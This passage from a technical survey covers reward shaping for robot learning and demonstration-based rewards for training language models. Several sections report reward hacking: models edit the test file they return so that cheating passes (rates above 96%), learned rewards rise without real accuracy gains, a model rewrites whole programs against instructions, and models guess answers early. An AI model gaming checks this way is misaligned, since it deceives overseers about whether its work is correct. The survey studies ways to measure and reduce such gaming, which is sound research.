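where m is a margin. With estimates of 0.6 and 0.65 at the reference moments and a margin of 0.1, an estimate of 0.7 for the fallen cup incurs a penalty of 0.04, and anything up to 0.5 incurs none. Similar rules cover stalls and losses from which the robot never recovers. Successful recordings still get time labels, which fix the scale.

The scale of the model's estimates was essential. A model trained further on the comparisons alone satisfied 59% of the comparisons for unrecovered losses in a test set, the most of any version. But its estimates varied by only about 0.002 within a recording, so using it as a potential would give almost no reward. A model trained on time labels alone had a wide range of estimates but satisfied 42% of the comparisons. A model trained on both satisfied 54%, with a range of about 0.51.

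Nie and colleagues then trained agents on four simulated tasks and averaged their success over the course of learning. The combined model gave 36.7%. Time labels alone gave 19.6%, and adding comparisons between whole attempts, of the kind Robometer uses, gave 19.4%. The shaping reward depends on when the cup fell, which can't be determined from a judgment of the whole attempt.

The agents receive the task reward plus γp′ − p, with a potential of 0 in terminal states. The table gives success rates after a fixed amount of training on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated robot tasks. It averages five runs over 40 tasks in four groups, and every agent starts from the same pretrained policy.

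| Reward | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 36.8% | 47.4% | 66.4% | 26.8% |
| Robo-Dopamine | 36.7% | 57.6% | 64.0% | 31.7% |
| Robometer | 34.0% | 60.6% | 56.4% | 40.9% |
| Event2Reward | 46.9% | 72.2% | 76.3% | 54.6% |

In the Spatial and Goal groups, the two older models did no better than the task reward alone, and Robometer did clearly worse in Goal. Unequal preparation may also have affected their scores, since Robo-Dopamine had one demonstration per task to adapt to, while the other two models had 200 recordings per group.

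Nie and colleagues allowed 30 minutes of training on real Franka arms. Their method averaged 60.0% success on three insertion tasks, compared with 37.8% for Robometer and 23.3% for the sparse reward. On three easier tasks, the figures were 90.0%, 81.7% and 66.7%. For each task, a person spent about a minute marking the mistakes in the five imperfect recordings.

### Dropping the object at the last moment

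An accurate potential causes a problem when an agent makes progress and then loses it. Suppose a robot carries an object almost to its place, reaching a potential of 0.9, and then drops it, returning the potential to 0. Ignoring discounting, it has gained 0.9 and lost 0.9, so its shaping rewards add up to 0, the same as if it had never picked the object up. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) call this potential collapse in *Beyond Pixels*. They argue that it makes training unstable and keeps the agent from learning which parts of a failed attempt went well.

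Their remedy is a second potential that remembers. They divide the range of the first potential into equal levels, or milestones, and record the highest milestone m that the agent has reached in the episode. Ψ(m) is the sum of the bonuses for all milestones up to m, and the reward becomes

R + [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + [γΨ(m′) − Ψ(m)]

With milestones at 1/3, 2/3 and 1, each worth 0.1, the robot that dropped its object has passed two and holds on to 0.2.

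Xu and colleagues prove that this leaves the optimal policies unchanged, provided that m counts as part of the state. Their proof covers episodes that never end, with γ below 1. There the robot loses the 0.2 slowly, because every step after the drop subtracts (1 − γ) × 0.2. If the episode ends, the guarantee requires a final potential of 0, so the robot loses the whole 0.2 then, and the two failed attempts have equal totals again. If the program lets the robot keep the 0.2, the totals differ, but the guarantee no longer holds and partial work is rewarded in its own right, as in Hu and colleagues' training of language models. Under the guarantee, milestones can therefore only delay the loss, but the delay may still help because the agent no longer loses all its credit at the moment of the drop.

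To compute the first potential, a program tracks points on the gripper, the object and the target in three dimensions, and a short formula written by a language model turns their positions into a measure of progress. An automatic search tunes the formula's constants on five demonstrations. After 20 minutes of training on a real Franka arm, agents using the full reward opened a box and inserted a peg in all 20 trials of each task. Agents using ReWiND's reward succeeded in 8 and 5 trials, respectively, and those using a sparse reward in none. After an hour, agents using the full reward unscrewed a light bulb in 9 of 20 trials, while agents using the other rewards never did.

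The formula also worked in new conditions without any change. New agents learned to open the box with the camera turned by nearly 45 degrees (15 of 20 trials) and to open two unfamiliar boxes (18 and 17 of 20). Xu and colleagues report ablations that vary the tracking, the formula and the number of demonstrations but not the milestones, so it is unclear how much the milestones contributed.

### When the success signal is learned too

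The invariance theorem holds however inaccurate the progress model is. A model that gives a dropped cup the same score as one placed on a shelf can waste a lot of training, but it can't make a bad policy optimal as long as its estimates enter the reward only through a correctly discounted potential that is 0 wherever an episode ends.

The discussion so far takes the task reward as given. In a simulator, the program can check directly whether the drawer is closed. On a real robot, success has to be judged by observing the scene. Tan and colleagues use the progress model for this, so that the robot can train without a person watching, and set r_gold to 1 once estimated progress reaches 0.95. An error near the top of the scale then changes the task reward as well as the potential. The theorem still holds, but the optimal policy it preserves is now the best one for reaching states that the model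 scores at 0.95 or more.

In the corridor task, suppose the model scores the second cell of the short corridor at 0.96. If the score serves only as a potential, the agent gains 0.9 × 0.96 = 0.864 for entering the cell and loses 0.96 on the next step, and these cancel after discounting. Walking on to the goal is still best, with a return of 0.729. If the same score also triggers the success reward and ends the episode, the agent receives 1 on its second move, for a return of 0.9, so it has no reason to go to the goal.

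Tan and colleagues' model correctly classified the outcomes of 180 real attempts 92.8% of the time. That is good for a camera-based model, but the attempts came from policies that were not optimized to score well with it. An agent in training will repeat whatever earns the reward, including behavior the model rewards only because of a rare error. Tan and colleagues offer an optional safeguard that compares the progress estimated from the start with the progress estimated from the goal. The two estimates tend to differ in unfamiliar scenes, in which case the program leaves the recorded progress almost unchanged. The safeguard won't catch an error that both estimates share.

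Liang and colleagues used learned models on a real robot arm, both to reward the agent and to decide when it had finished. With RoboReward, an earlier model that scores attempts from 1 to 5, the robot often got the top score for picking up the wrong object. The episode then ended as a success, and training reinforced the mistake. Training with RoboReward raised success at putting a bowl on a table from 20% to 55%, while training with Robometer, which has a separate output for success, raised it to 85%. On a two-stage task, where the model also decided when to start the second stage, success reached 70% with Robometer and stayed at the original 20% with RoboReward.

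Robometer's greater accuracy made this failure rarer but did not restore the guarantee. A contact sensor in the socket or a person with a button could restore it for many tasks, because the progress model would then supply only the potential. But the person would have to stay with the robot, which Tan and colleagues wanted to avoid.

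## Demonstration-based rewards for language models

When reinforcement learning trains a language model to solve problems, the state is the problem plus whatever the model has written so far. Each action adds a token (a word or part of one), and the episode ends with the finished answer. The task reward is usually given at the end, and is 1 if the final answer is right or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. This reward is extremely sparse on problems the model almost never solves. The usual algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), compares several attempts at the same problem, as in *TEV*, so the model learns nothing from a problem when all the attempts fail.

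Demonstrations are easier to obtain, because people and stronger models have written out solutions to many hard problems. The standard way to use them is supervised fine-tuning, which is behavioural cloning for text and raises the probability of each recorded token given the tokens before it. This trains the model only to continue the expert's text, although in use it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes. A reward based on the solutions lets the model be trained on its own text, but the designer again has to decide how the reward should depend on similarity to those solutions.

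### Similarity to the expert's next step

Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, score a model's work one step at a time. They start from 1,000 hard problems with solutions by DeepSeek R1, a larger model, and cut each solution at its numbered steps. A solution with N steps gives N − 1 exercises. Each exercise shows the model the problem and the expert's steps so far, and asks for the next step. The model first reasons at whatever length it likes, then writes its step. Only the step earns a reward:

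r = 2M / T

T is the combined length of the model's step and the expert's, and M is the total length of the matching parts. A standard Python routine finds the longest stretch the two steps share, then looks for more matches on either side of it. Identical steps score 1, steps with nothing in common score 0, and a response in the wrong format scores −1.

Suppose the problem is to solve 3x + 5 = 20 and the expert's next step is "3x=15". The table compares character by character.

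| Model's step | Correct? | M | T | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x=15 | yes | 5 | 10 | 1 |
| 3x=25 | no, it adds 5 instead of subtracting | 4 | 10 | 0.8 |
| x=5 | yes, and the problem is solved | 3 | 8 | 0.75 |
| 15=3x | yes, with the sides swapped | 2 | 10 | 0.4 |
| x+5/3=20/3 | yes, dividing by 3 first | 2 | 15 | 0.27 |

The wrong step scores higher than every correct one except the expert's own. Real steps are longer, so a single error lowers the score even less. In a step of 150 characters, one wrong digit lowers it by less than 0.01, while a correct step that uses another method may score much lower because it shares little text with the expert's. The score also drops when a model merges two steps, renames a variable or explains more than the expert did.

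This is a direct bonus, and it is the only reward during this training. A potential could not replace it because each exercise ends after one step. With a terminal potential of 0, every possible step in an exercise would receive the same shaping reward.

The method can still work because a step that follows the expert's approach is more likely to be correct than a random one, and the reasoning before the step is unconstrained. Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and averaged its scores on four sets of difficult maths problems.

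| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 24.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the full reasoning | 16.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the final solutions | 16.3% |
| Answer checking | 24.5% |
| Answer checking, starting from late in the solution | 26.6% |
| Step similarity | 27.6% |
| Step similarity, then answer checking | 28.3% |

Imitation alone made the model worse, and answer checking alone made no difference. The method in the fifth row is much the same as the one behind Salimans and Chen's agent for Montezuma's Revenge, and it scored within a point of the similarity reward. The gap may be even smaller, because the seven scores printed for step similarity average 26.9%, not 27.6%, perhaps because of a misprint. Two of the four tests are also so small that solving one more problem raises the score by more than 3 points.

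The results depend on how solutions are scored and which exercises are kept. Scoring the whole solution at once gave an average of 25.9%. Deng and colleagues discard exercises on which all the model's attempts score nearly the same. Without this filter, the average was 24.7%, no better than the untrained model.

Rewarding similarity to the expert's solution first and correct answers afterwards gave the best result. This order works like a similarity bonus that fades to zero, because the second stage no longer penalises a correct solution for differing from the expert's.

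Deng and colleagues also applied the method to software repair, where each step is a command and the demonstrations are 5,000 successful repairs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When given the right file to edit, their model fixed 14.8% of the problems in a standard test, compared with 5.8% for the starting model and 8.4% for a version fine-tuned by another group. That group used different demonstrations, so the reward may not explain the whole difference between the two groups' models.

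They report no measurement of reward hacking. Solutions did not become noticeably longer, so the improvement did not come from simply writing more.

### A reward learned from solutions

A learned reward could in principle recognise a correct step however the model words it. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) train a discriminator for this purpose in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, R-AIRL, is named after AIRL and uses the same reward, log D − log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's probability that a token belongs to good reasoning. R-AIRL leaves out AIRL's separate network for the potential, so its reward is a direct score with no invariance guarantee. It averages the score over an attempt's tokens, so the model can't increase its reward just by adding tokens, as a GAIL agent can by prolonging an episode.

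A discriminator trained to separate expert text from model text would mostly learn the expert's style. Fanconi and colleagues therefore label as good the expert's solutions and any attempt by the model that reaches the expert's final answer. They label as bad the attempts that reach a different answer and expert solutions with planted errors, such as a changed number or a flipped sign.

Comparing the model's answer with the expert's is an answer check if the expert's answer is right, although they present the method as learning without an answer checker. In a test with a smaller model on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, accuracy was 31% without this comparison and 56% with it. Much of the useful information therefore seems to come from the final answers rather than the demonstrated reasoning.

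The discriminator can score only the last token (sparse), every 15th token (interval) or every token (dense). The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects) and MedReason (medical questions).

| Training | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | MedReason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 70.1% | 48.1% | 65.4% |
| R-AIRL, sparse | 85.8% | 48.5% | 67.1% |
| R-AIRL, interval | 78.8% | 50.6% | 66.3% |
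| R-AIRL, dense | 38.4% | 43.8% | 67.6% |
| Answer checker | 89.0% | 53.5% | 69.2% |

The sparse variant came close to the answer checker on GSM8K. The comparison doesn't include the untrained model, so some of the 15.7-point lead over fine-tuning may exist because fine-tuning made the model worse, as in Deng and colleagues' results. On the other two benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and MedReason, the gains over fine-tuning are within the margin of error. With Llama 3.1 8B, another open model, all three variants did worse than fine-tuning on both. Their best scores were 43.3% on MMLU-Pro and 77.6% on MedReason, against 47.2% and 79.5% for fine-tuning. Scores on olympiad-style problems stayed below 5% with every method.

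The dense reward gives more detailed feedback but performed worst on GSM8K by a wide margin. It did help locate errors. When Fanconi and colleagues planted one mistake in a correct solution, the dense reward fell most sharply within one token of it 47.6% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 answers also raised the densely trained model's accuracy from 38.4% to 55.7%. A score can therefore be informative about finished text and still work poorly as a training reward, because training also reinforces the discriminator's mistakes.

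Fanconi and colleagues saw signs of this during training on MMLU-Pro, where the learned reward sometimes rose without a lasting gain in accuracy. They found it more common with denser rewards but give no rate. They did measure one shortcut, which was rewarding correct formatting. In the smaller model, the correlation between the reward and correct formatting fell from 0.28 without the answer comparison to 0.11 when training included both that comparison and the planted errors. The correlation with correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.54.

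### Correct, and similar to human work

An answer checker can also miss things that matter. A program can pass its tests after a needless rewrite, or because the model changed the tests. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, keep the checker and add a discriminator trained on demonstrations, usually by people. Their method, VARL (Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning), multiplies the two:

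reward = c × D

Here c is 1 if the output passes the check and 0 otherwise, and D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the output is a demonstration. A wrong answer gets a reward of 0 even if D is high. Multiplying c by AIRL's log D − log(1 − D) would not work, because a correct answer with D = 0.2 would get a reward of −1.39, which is lower than the 0 for a wrong answer.

The formula can be rewritten as c − c(1 − D), the task reward minus a penalty for correct answers that look unlike the demonstrations. This is not potential-based shaping, because the penalty depends on the finished answer and nothing cancels it. Any correct answer still gets a higher reward than any wrong one, but a less accurate policy can get a higher average reward than a more accurate one. For example, a policy that is right 90% of the time with D = 0.3 averages 0.27, while one that is right 50%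 of the time with D = 0.6 averages 0.30. VARL allows this on purpose, because it is meant to teach the style of the demonstrations as well as the right answer.

In a test on repairing short Python programs, VARL raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 65% and kept its edits about as small as human ones. A model trained on the checker alone reached similar accuracy but rewrote whole programs, despite instructions not to.

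In story writing, the "check" was whether another language model preferred the generated story to a human one. VARL raised the share of generated stories that won from 2% to 22%. A model trained on the preference alone won slightly more often, but over half its stories had an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of human stories. VARL's discriminator was given summaries of the stories. When it was given the full text, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the model's stories swung up and down during training.

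Damani and colleagues measured reward hacking directly in a third task, Countdown-Code. The model has to combine three or four numbers to reach a target. It returns both its solution and the file that tests it, so it can cheat by editing the test. The demonstrations came from o4-mini, an OpenAI model, and 10% of them contained cheating. The hacking rate is the share of outputs that pass the returned test minus the share that pass the original one.

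Models trained on the checker after fine-tuning had hacking rates above 96%, even with a penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model. VARL's hacking rate was 1%, and its true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. Hacking appeared around the 30th step of VARL's training, then fell almost to zero.

A rough calculation shows why multiplying c and D helps. Suppose 90% of the model's passing outputs cheat, compared with 10% of the demonstrations. An ideal discriminator then gives D = 0.1 to a cheat and 0.9 to an honest solution. If honest attempts succeed 20% of the time, their average reward is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, compared with 0.1 for cheats. Adding c and D would give both an average of 1.1, assuming that failed honest attempts get the same D as successful ones. In the experiment, adding the rewards did much worse than multiplying them on this task, though it made little difference in program repair.

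Even an ideal discriminator would not remove cheating altogether. Once the model cheated less often than the demonstrations, a cheat would look more like a demonstration than a model output, and D would rise above 0.5. The measured cheating rate of 1% is well below the demonstrations' 10%, possibly because the discriminator also keeps training on old outputs, including cheats. Damani and colleagues caution that the method won't always prevent reward hacking. It needs demonstrations of mostly good behavior and a discriminator that can distinguish that behavior from reward hacking.

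### Credit for reaching points in a solution

The closest of these methods to potential-based shaping ignores wording and rewards intermediate results. Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, break one reference solution into n points, such as a lemma or an intermediate quantity, with the final answer as the last. Let φ(s) be the share of points that the model has reached by state s. Each segment of its work earns

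φ(s′) − φ(s)

so points count once, and repeating a result earns nothing. If the model reaches a later point by another route, the earlier points leading to it count as reached too. A correct final answer therefore always brings the total to 1, even if the solution looks nothing like the reference.

With no discounting, this equals the task reward plus a potential-based term, except that a failed attempt keeps its final potential, as in *TEV*.

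They prove that the best policies are the same as under answer checking, provided some policy can always reach the answer, because only such a policy gets the maximum average reward of 1. If no policy can, training can favour partial work over finishing, as in *TEV*. The incentive to do partial work is stronger here, because with ten points a failed attempt can get 0.9 of the reward for a successful one, compared with at most a fifth in *TEV*.

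The result also holds only if the agent trains without discounting. With γ below 1, this reward is missing a discount factor, the same error that made the long corridor the best route under the simple progress reward in the corridor task.

Demonstration-based rewards should give a clearer signal on long problems. Suppose a problem has n parts and the model solves each with probability p, independently. If only the final answer is checked, the signal-to-noise ratio of each update is proportional to p^(n/2), so with p = 0.7, going from 10 parts to 20 cuts it by a factor of about six. With a separate reward for each part, the ratio grows with the square root of n if the parts are independent, and stays roughly constant if each depends on the one before.

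Fu and colleagues tested this with a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on GSM-Infinite, which generates word problems of adjustable length. A Gemini model judged which points each attempt had reached. The table gives success rates after equal amounts of training.

| Reward | Length 8 | Length 16 | Length 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Answer checking | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
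| Likelihood of the reference answer | 82.8% | 12.6% | 9.8% |
| Logical soundness of each segment | 32.9% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| Points reached, one reward per attempt | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Points reached, one reward per segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

Rewarding each segment did slightly worse than answer checking on the short problems but far better on the longer ones. Rewarding logical soundness helped little, perhaps because a step can be valid without bringing the solution closer to the answer.

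The results on real maths problems were less one-sided. On problems from the 2025 Harvard–MIT tournament, point matching had the highest success rate, 37.9% against 35.4% for answer checking. On the 2025 AIME, a US competition, it scored lower, 53.5% against 56.0%. It helped most on problems that the starting model had failed to solve in 16 attempts each, where it beat the best alternative, which gives the model part of the reference solution as a hint.

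Training on those problems also taught models with a limit of 8,000 tokens per attempt to guess an answer early and stop. Models with a limit of 4,000 never solved a problem during training, so all their reward came from intermediate points, and they did as well or better when later given 16,000 tokens. Fu and colleagues suspect that pressure to finish within the limit caused the guessing. The reward doesn't discourage guessing, since a lucky guess earns credit for every point in the solution.

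They don't report how often a model earned points by misleading the judge. They chose the judge's instructions by checking that its scores rose with the model's actual chance of success. The rank correlation was 0.856, compared with 0.768 for an ordinary grading prompt. As with learned progress models, this correlation may not hold once a model trains against the judge.
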